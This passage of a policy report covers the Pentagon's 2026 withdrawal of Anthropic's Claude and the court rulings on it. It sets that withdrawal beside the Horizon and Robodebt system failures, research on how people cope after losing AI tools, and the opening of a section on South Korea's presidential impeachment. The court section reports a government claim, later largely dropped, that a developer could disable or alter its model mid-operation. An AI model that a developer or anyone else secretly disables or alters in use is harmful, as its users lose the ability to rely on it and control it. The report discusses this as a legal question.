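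The 220 days therefore run from the order to the announcement. Use could have ended a little earlier, or later if some office had not yet complied.

### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. One lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to guard against sabotage by an adversary, and that case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco. Under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, Anthropic had to sue in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

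Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, early in the case, and again on 27 August, after considering the full record. The second ruling came on the day the President's six months ran out. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the statute. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August the government had largely dropped that claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect, and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company.

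Judge Lin doubted that anyone had feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department. In its *Order* of 8 April 2026, the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the prospect of a court managing the military's supply of AI during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried that the model was unpredictable, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation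 "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The judges divided the same way on 25 September, when the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains the majority's reasoning. They considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, and they read the 2018 law as requiring no proof of malice. They attributed the designation to the failure of the contract talks, whereas Lin had seen retaliation for speech.

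Both courts had to consider what the government's continued dealings with Anthropic meant, since a department that relies on a product for months in wartime does not seem to regard it as an urgent danger. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in requiring it to keep supplying Claude while forbidding contractors to use it. The D.C. Circuit majority was not persuaded. Continued use is good evidence that the department needed Claude but weak evidence about whether officials feared it, because an institution may sincerely conclude that a system is risky and still be unable to work without it for several months.

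Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warned that American firms could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

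Seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, supported the request a week later. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before assembling the reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because its full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by late November.

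The rulings matter a great deal to Anthropic and to the contractors who use its products, but they had little power to keep Claude in the Pentagon. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her August ruling did not stop the phase-out. Anthropic could win every case and still have no right to a contract, whereas a president who persuades a court that his removal was unlawful returns to office.

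Better relations with the White House did not prevent the withdrawal either. The administration was already divided in early September, when a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026). Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's announcement and called him "great". Those who had delayed in the hope of a political settlement had come close to getting one, but the department still announced the end of its use of Claude.

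### What use remained

Michael went on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his answers. He said that he still considered the company a supply chain risk and that its terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two that Lin had described as the only ones still in dispute.

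The interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for the things Anthropic refused to do. In October the department had said without qualification that use had ceased. Michael's answer left open the possibility of other uses, though he didn't say there were any.

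Any remaining use is most likely in cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began using Mythos around April, after Hegseth had ordered Anthropic's removal. In May, Michael said the model's ability to find and repair software flaws made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling together. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

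Anthropic has since made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, easier for public bodies to obtain. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could now use it through Amazon's government cloud, including for work under US arms-export rules. Officials who want Anthropic's cyber model therefore have an approved route to it, though this doesn't show that any military unit has signed up. Pressure for a reversal is likely to arise because the model does something they can't easily get elsewhere.

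### Several models in place of one

Michael told reporters in September that depending on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since any developer might fall behind its rivals. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026) reports that he made a similar point in May, when he called reliance on one partner irresponsible and the department announced agreements with Nvidia, SpaceX and others. With several approved models on its networks, the department should find the next withdrawal easier, at least where staff have not built their work around how one particular model behaves.

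Michael also said that users were pleased. He said those on Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could have been accurate when they were given, because the rival companies released new models in the six months between them. But Michael was defending a policy and the contractor was complaining about one, and neither cited survey or test results.

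Another official was less positive when speaking to Vincent in September. Using Claude on a home computer, this official said, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email, so the difference may not show how much the Pentagon lost with Claude. ChatGPT with fewer restrictions might have saved much of the same time, and Claude might have been nearly as slow on the government's platform.

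The department still faced suppliers' conditions after it changed supplier. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff. It now says its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These stated limits are close to the two for which Anthropic lost its place, although their wording and enforcement may differ in ways that mattered to the department.

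The department replaced Claude with other AI models rather than going back to working without AI. Some offices used spreadsheets to fill a gap in March, but none of the officials quoted, for or against the order, proposed keeping them. By September the department had put ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. One department official had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

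## Two faulty government systems: Horizon was kept, Robodebt was stopped

Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, records transactions and adds them up. Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, and its central step was to divide a year's income by 26. Neither is AI in the modern sense, but this report includes them because courts and public inquiries have spent years documenting what happened after each proved to be at fault, and no AI model yet has a record that long. Both systems seriously harmed large numbers of people. The Post Office still runs its branches on Horizon, seven years after a judge found the earlier versions unreliable, whereas the Australian government ended Robodebt's central practice with one announcement.

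### How Horizon turned errors into debts

Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract to the Post Office, have used Horizon since 2000. It was designed by ICL, a computer company since absorbed into Fujitsu, which now operates the system. Every four or five weeks, each branch has to balance its accounts. Horizon takes the cash and stock the branch held at the start of the period, adds what came in, and subtracts what went out to calculate what should be there at the end. The subpostmaster then counts what is actually there. If Horizon has recorded a transaction wrongly, the count can fall short of Horizon's figure even though no cash or stock is missing.

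The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for such shortfalls. More than 900 were wrongly prosecuted, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. The Post Office brought most of these cases, and other bodies such as the Crown Prosecution Service brought the rest. Some subpostmasters went to prison, and some took their own lives. Many more used their savings to cover the supposed losses, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*.

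A small case shows how hard such an error was to contest. In October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch paid a British Telecom bill of £76.09. The Post Office's management data attributed a reversal of the payment to the subpostmaster, so the Post Office charged him that amount, which he paid. But he denied making the reversal and, worried about his reputation, brought in a forensic accountant. The full audit records, which the Post Office could obtain only through Fujitsu, showed that he was right.

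The Lepton case comes from *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling of 16 December 2019 on how reliable Horizon had been. A group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates had sued the Post Office, which maintained that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls. Fraser found that the first version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that the second, used until 2017, was only slightly better. Under both there was a material risk that Horizon had caused a given shortfall. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

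Fujitsu had known of some of these bugs for a long time. One of its staff wrote in February 2006 that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu could also change the data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. It probably did so about once a day over the life of the system, according to the Post Office Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

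Fraser judged the third version, which had replaced the second in 2017, much less harshly. The experts on both sides agreed that it was relatively robust, and he stressed that his findings were about the past. He did not order the Post Office to stop using Horizon, and what he found about the current version would have given him little reason to. The Post Office had kept a bad system for some 17 years and then a tolerable one, for different reasons.

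### Denial before 2019

Until the judgment, the Post Office kept Horizon mostly because it would not admit that anything was wrong. On 1 July 2016 Paula Vennells, then its chief executive, read a critical blog post about the system and asked colleagues for a point-by-point report. One of them called for an urgent review, but later that day told the same people to stand down. The surviving emails are too heavily redacted to show why. That month the board approved a strategy that described the organisation's IT as "not fit for purpose, expensive and difficult to change", and the Post Office's solicitors told the subpostmasters that its investigations pointed to human error or dishonesty in the branches.

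The Post Office went on to spend £100 million defending the litigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal contribution*. That is more than half of what it later expected a new system to cost.

Some executives had already seen that leaving would be hard. The minutes of a January 2017 meeting, quoted by Fraser, record that talks with Fujitsu would be tough because the Post Office "do not hold the power". According to the minutes, Fujitsu saw the contract as a cash cow. If Fujitsu would not cooperate, the only choice was to start building an alternative. The Post Office was locked in to its supplier. It relied on Fujitsu even to find out whether a shortfall came from a bug, so it could not judge the product without asking the company that sold it.

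### Five years of trying to leave

The Post Office started building that alternative in 2021. It called the project New Branch IT (NBIT) and meant to develop it in-house. The Post Office also said in a contract notice that year that it planned to let some of Fujitsu's development services expire in March 2023 and to gain access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property.

Horizon's replacement, NBIT, was forecast to cost £180 million and be finished in 2025. By 2024 the expected cost had risen to £1.1 billion, completion had slipped to 2030, and the system was on trial in five branches, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Post Office brings in new IT chief as it awaits funding for Horizon replacement*. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal* gives a higher estimate of up to £2 billion, against a planned £200 million, and says staff heard that the government had refused to pay the project's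 running costs of £1 million a week. The Post Office paused development in late 2024, according to Computing's *Post Office halts development of Horizon replacement, facing backlash*, and later abandoned NBIT.

The Post Office then sought outside suppliers. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* put the budget at £492 million, with £322.8 million for a services supplier and £169.2 million for a software supplier.

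The Post Office still needed someone to run Horizon, so it kept extending its July 1999 contract with Fujitsu. An extension to March 2026 cost £40.8 million, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office Horizon scandal victims criticise £40M Fujitsu contract extension*. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Post Office said the next extension, to March 2027, costs £41 million before VAT, although some newspapers reported £47 million. Its official notice of that extension said it needed the year "to allow for continuity" and might need another six to twelve months after that.

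Each of these decisions was easy to defend when it was made. A further year of Horizon cost about £41 million, and NBIT's 2024 price was nearly 27 times that. The comparison is loose, because a new system would also have run for many years and done more. But a finance director who has to keep the branches open next April will nearly always find it cheaper to extend the old system, and the same can be true the following year.

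The outside procurement has gone better than NBIT did, though slowly. In 2026 the Post Office chose the consultancy Accenture and the American retail-software company OneView Commerce. It expected to sign both contracts in early June, according to its announcement *Horizon Replacement Programme*. Accenture signed first. By 30 June the Post Office had put off signing OneView's contract, for the new tills, three times (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). On 24 August OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had signed the contract, worth £141 million before VAT.

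Horizon was therefore still in use in late 2026. Accenture is to take over running it from Fujitsu while the two new suppliers build its replacement. Fujitsu may well leave before Horizon is retired. When the Post Office signed with Accenture, it said that Fujitsu would stay until everyone had agreed a timetable for Fujitsu's exit. OneView has said only that its tills will arrive in phases.

### Why nobody could switch Horizon off

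The Post Office has more than 11,500 branches, which use Horizon for much more than accounting. Horizon prices stamps, takes payments, and sends the details of gas bills, vehicle tax and bank withdrawals to the relevant companies and public bodies. Each service needs its own software, and the Post Office has been adding services since before the first branch went live. Fraser thought these additions were one of the main reasons the system was so complicated.

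A branch that lost Horizon could still sell stamps for cash and write the sales in a notebook, but it would struggle to check a bank customer's balance or tell an electricity company that a bill had been paid. Before Horizon, subpostmasters kept accounts on paper or with simpler software, but branches then offered fewer services, and the Post Office has given no sign that it could return to those methods. It says 99 per cent of British bank customers can use their accounts at its counters, and in some places the nearest alternative is far away.

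A government spokesperson quoted in The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* said that the continued use of Horizon showed "past under-investment, which can't be rectified overnight", and that postmasters needed tools in the meantime. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because much of the delay came from the years in which the Post Office insisted that it had no problem to fix, and from its failure to build a replacement.

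The Post Office could have ended the worst of the harm while keeping Horizon running. Horizon produced wrong figures, but people at the Post Office decided to treat those figures as proof of theft. The bookkeeping had to continue, but they could have stopped prosecuting subpostmasters without closing any counters. They could also have consulted the audit records before suspending anyone, which Fraser called "obvious common sense". The wrongful convictions date from 1999 to 2015, so the Post Office had stopped relying on Horizon to convict people years before it started trying to replace the system.

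Keeping Horizon was also expensive once redress for the earlier years is counted. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, well above the £1.1 billion price of NBIT. Most of that money has come from taxpayers. In July, LBC reported that Fujitsu had yet to pay any compensation directly to subpostmasters.

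### The averaging error in Robodebt

Australia pays working-age benefits fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls as their earnings rise. The tax office records what each employer paid a person over the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used software to compare the two records. If they did not match and the recipient did not produce better evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

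A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no earnings. A recipient may earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. A woman works for the first half of the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in all.

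Spread evenly over 26 fortnights, her annual income of $26,000 comes to $1,000 in each, including those in which she had no work. Someone who earns $1,000 in a fortnight is $900 over the limit and loses $450 of benefit, which leaves an entitlement of $50. The software would therefore calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and send her a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

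The method is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight. People who move on and off benefits seldom do, so the department was applying it to the group for which it worked worst.

Centrelink staff had averaged incomes before, but they had usually asked employers for payroll records when something looked wrong. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, which could mean payslips from several years earlier and from employers that had since closed. This saved the department a great deal of work, and it went from carrying out about 20,000 of these checks a year to starting about that many a week at the scheme's height.

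### How Robodebt ended

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. The government started the scheme anyway in 2015 and counted the expected savings in its budget. When newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017, the social services minister, Christian Porter, said the system was working well.

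In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in several later cases. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level and into public view, but the department did not appeal. It accepted each ruling for the recipient involved and kept sending the same letters to everyone else. A draft opinion from an outside law firm in 2018 also found the practice unlawful, but officials never had it finalized.

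Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then took the matter to the Federal Court. It filed its first case early in 2019 for a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, but the department cancelled her debt, making the case moot. Its second case was for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay an alleged debt, and this time the lawyers kept the case going. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

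On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. Eight days later it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared by consent that her debt had no lawful basis.

Refunds and compensation took longer. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. That November it settled a class action for a further A$112 million in compensation and dropped its claim to other debts it had not yet collected. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, found that the government had asserted at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and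 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Why Robodebt could stop

When the government stopped averaging incomes, Centrelink kept paying everyone's benefits because a different system handled payments. Its staff could still look for real overpayments by asking for records of what people had earned each fortnight, though they would find fewer and each would take longer. The government also lost savings it had counted on. But no recipient, shop or bank depended on the debt notices, so the government did not need to find a replacement before it acted.

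Even so, officials defended Robodebt for a long time. The government stopped it more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling and about five years after the first legal warning. The delay wasn't needed to keep a service running. Ministers had promised savings, senior officials had put their names to the scheme, and the longer they defended it, the more awkward it became to admit that the earlier debts were unlawful too. The Post Office behaved much the same way before 2019.

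Once the Australian government could no longer defend Robodebt, it could stop the scheme at once. After the Post Office lost in court, it had to keep using Horizon while it looked for a replacement, and seven years later it was still maintaining the old system and only starting on the new one. Whether the task had to continue mattered more to the speed of withdrawal than how badly people had been harmed. Horizon's victims had suffered at least as badly as Robodebt's, and many had gone to prison, but this did not make Horizon any quicker to withdraw.

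Another possible explanation is that Robodebt's debts were unlawful, whereas nobody argued that the Post Office broke the law by keeping its accounts on Horizon. Horizon had also improved by 2019, so ending it was less urgent than it would have been ten years earlier. Both differences must have mattered. But if the unlawful calculation had been in the system that pays Australian benefits, the same court ruling would have led to a much slower withdrawal. Millions of people would have needed their next payment, so the government would have had to correct the system while it was running, or keep using it until a replacement was ready.

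When a system does work that must continue, withdrawing it means replacing it, and the speed of the withdrawal depends on the replacement. The Pentagon could choose from several finished models when it gave up Claude. The Post Office could find no finished system that did everything Horizon did, and it lost several years trying to write one. A president's work must also continue every day, but a constitution normally specifies in advance who takes over. The Post Office, by contrast, began looking for Horizon's successor more than twenty years after signing the contract with Fujitsu.

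## What people can still do when an AI tool is taken away

The Post Office kept Horizon running, and the Pentagon kept Claude until it had other models, so neither learned how well its staff would have coped without the system or a replacement. Researchers have measured how well people coped in a few settings where they lost an AI tool. Software developers in Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and doctors in Poland did some examinations with AI and others without it. The losses in performance were mostly modest, but the studies covered short periods, and the doctors had learned their work before the tools arrived.

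### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded. The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because Italian users had not chosen to stop and users in neighbouring countries carried on as before.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users with about 6,400 Austrian and French users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

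Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured releases, which are versions of a program that are ready for other people to install. On a given day, about 2.4 per cent of users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. In the first two working days of the ban, the figure for Italians fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. Over the next three working days, the researchers detected no difference. Meanwhile, Italians searched Google much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably spent two days getting round the ban and then gone back to work.

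The halving is a weak result. It appeared only in releases, and only among users with an organisation, whose total activity on GitHub did not measurably change. The two economists later replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), in which they followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, although Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests).

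For the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub since 2017, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving these users code with errors they could not recognise, but allow that it may simply have distracted them.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban until four weeks after it ended. Activity, measured by new projects, contributions of code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 per cent when Italians lost ChatGPT. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4 per cent.

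Bonabi and colleagues found that the least experienced developers lost the most output, which contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky. The two studies covered different lengths of time, which may explain some of the disagreement, since a beginner could work well alone for two days and still get stuck in the third week. Bonabi and colleagues also counted activity without judging its quality. Their 6.4 per cent figure is still the better guide for an institution facing a withdrawal, because few withdrawals end within four days.

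The estimate is probably still too low for people who relied on ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) says of the earlier study that some of the developers may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have bypassed the block. Italy blocked ChatGPT about four months after its launch, and developers still had other tools, including GitHub's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and worked throughout the ban.

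### Evidence from 2026

The loss might be bigger today, because models are much better and many more people use them. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave researchers another chance to study this. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Claude Code can add a line to a developer's work naming the model that helped, so Hua could see what people switched to. During the suspension, about three-quarters of the Fable 5 group's proposed changes had a line naming Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark.

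The switch made almost no difference. Hua found that the share of proposed changes accepted into the project within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had Fable 5. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers did not slow down either. Each proposed about 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 during the suspension. After the model returned, only 27 per cent of their changes named it.

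Hua's measure could hardly have moved much, because projects were already accepting more than nine in ten changes. In a sample of about 2,000, the developers had approved 95 per cent of the accepted changes themselves, so acceptance is a weak measure of quality. Still, the result supports Nguyen's point that a customer can easily drop one model when another is nearly as good. It does not show what these developers would have done without any model.

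Outages come closer to that, but they last only hours. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examined share trading by ordinary investors in five-minute intervals and found that they traded 5.6 per cent less by volume during ChatGPT outages. Some of them evidently wanted ChatGPT's help before they bought or sold, but trading records cannot show whether they lost anything by waiting. Singapore Management University reports a similar limit in an earlier study of outages, which could not establish whether investors used ChatGPT to digest information, to choose their trades or for something unrelated to trading.

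Researchers will have many more outages to study. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the measurement company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counted a day if American users submitted more than ten times the usual number of complaints.

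These studies don't show whether the effect has grown since 2023, because each covered a different kind of loss. Bonabi and colleagues measured the loss of ChatGPT over four weeks, Hua measured the replacement of one model with a slightly weaker one, and the study by He looked at a pause of a few hours in a different activity. Losing every model for a month would probably set developers back more today than losing ChatGPT did in 2023, because they hand over more of their work. But they have more good alternatives now, so the loss of any single model may well affect them less.

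### Colonoscopy in Poland

A developer who loses an AI tool can usually look for another one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined doctors' own ability to spot abnormalities, which is harder to replace.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. For a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three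 months after.

Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

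When using the AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. That is higher than their rate on days without AI but lower than their rate before they had the system. If the AI caused the decline, a centre that withdrew the system would do worse, at least for a while, than if it had never introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues add that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whom AI had already made less careful.

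The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have been missing less serious growths.

### What the Polish study cannot show

The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI in the same months, so anything else that changed at the turn of the year could have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

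Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, and the decline remained, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They also acknowledge that the biggest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high by chance.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, an outside expert and professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was eroding doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such deskilling and treated the Polish result as an early signal.

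Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the system on other days and may have concentrated less when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who grow used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors can start concentrating again as soon as they have to, but they would need practice to relearn how to recognise a flat, pale adenoma.

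### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than the adenoma rate but needs no laboratory.

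The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before the AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after the AI is removed.

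That is encouraging for anyone planning a withdrawal, but it isn't conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall of about five percentage points. AI had not improved their results, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The trial also ran for more than three years, so the less experienced doctors could have improved through ordinary practice, which would hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI also did not fall.

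### Lost output and lost skill

When people lose a tool but still know how to do the work, their output falls, then recovers as they find substitutes or go back to older methods. How much they lose depends mainly on how long they take to adapt. Output recovered in this way in the first Italian paper, and the Norwegian results are consistent with the same pattern.

People who have lost the skill have to relearn the work, even if they can find time and a spreadsheet. Until they do, they work more slowly or make more mistakes. This retraining is part of the switching cost, and the amount required can grow unnoticed for as long as the system stays in use, because nobody needs the skill while the system works.

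An institution can lose a skill even if no individual forgets anything. Suppose an office has 20 people who can do a task by hand, and then buys a system to do it. Two of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only the system. If the system fails after a year, 18 people can go back to the old method and teach the other two. After eight years, four people would have to teach 16 while the work piled up, and those four would be badly out of practice. After ten years, nobody in the office has ever done the task by hand, though its emergency plan may still list "manual processing" as the fallback.

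The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel in March 2026 had worked with Claude for at most about two years. But anyone who took on a Post Office branch after 2000 has probably never balanced its accounts without Horizon.

The colonoscopy studies do not cover people who learned with the system from the start. The Polish doctors had decades of experience, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A doctor who trains with AI from the first day may never acquire the skill needed to work without it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study of trainees, which estimated that they needed to do 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate.

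Institutions can have people work without the system regularly, but this may not be enough to maintain their skills. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it, and their results on those examinations got worse. If the AI was the cause, practice alone did not protect them, at least in the first three months. A hospital that wants to rely on its doctors as a fallback would also have to check how well they do without the AI.

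## Impeachment: the removal of Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea

A doctor who loses an AI system falls back on her own skill, which may have faded, whereas a country that loses its president falls back on another officeholder, whom the constitution usually names in advance. South Korea relied on that provision for almost six months after President Yoon Suk Yeol sent soldiers into the legislature. Yoon lost his powers 11 days after declaring martial law and his office after 122 days. Three people took turns exercising the president's powers until voters chose a successor.

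### How impeachment works

Impeachment is a formal accusation against a public official, followed by a trial that can end in removal. Many impeached presidents stay in office, although people often use the word to mean removal itself. The US House of Representatives has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, and the Senate convicted none of them. In 1868, the Senate fell one vote short of convicting Andrew Johnson.

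The procedure matters most in presidential systems because, as Ohnesorge notes in *Comparing Impeachment Regimes*, heads of state there otherwise serve fixed terms. A parliament can dismiss a prime minister with an ordinary vote of no confidence. A president who has lost all support can stay until the next election unless someone can prove a serious enough offence. (A few countries also let voters recall a president early.)

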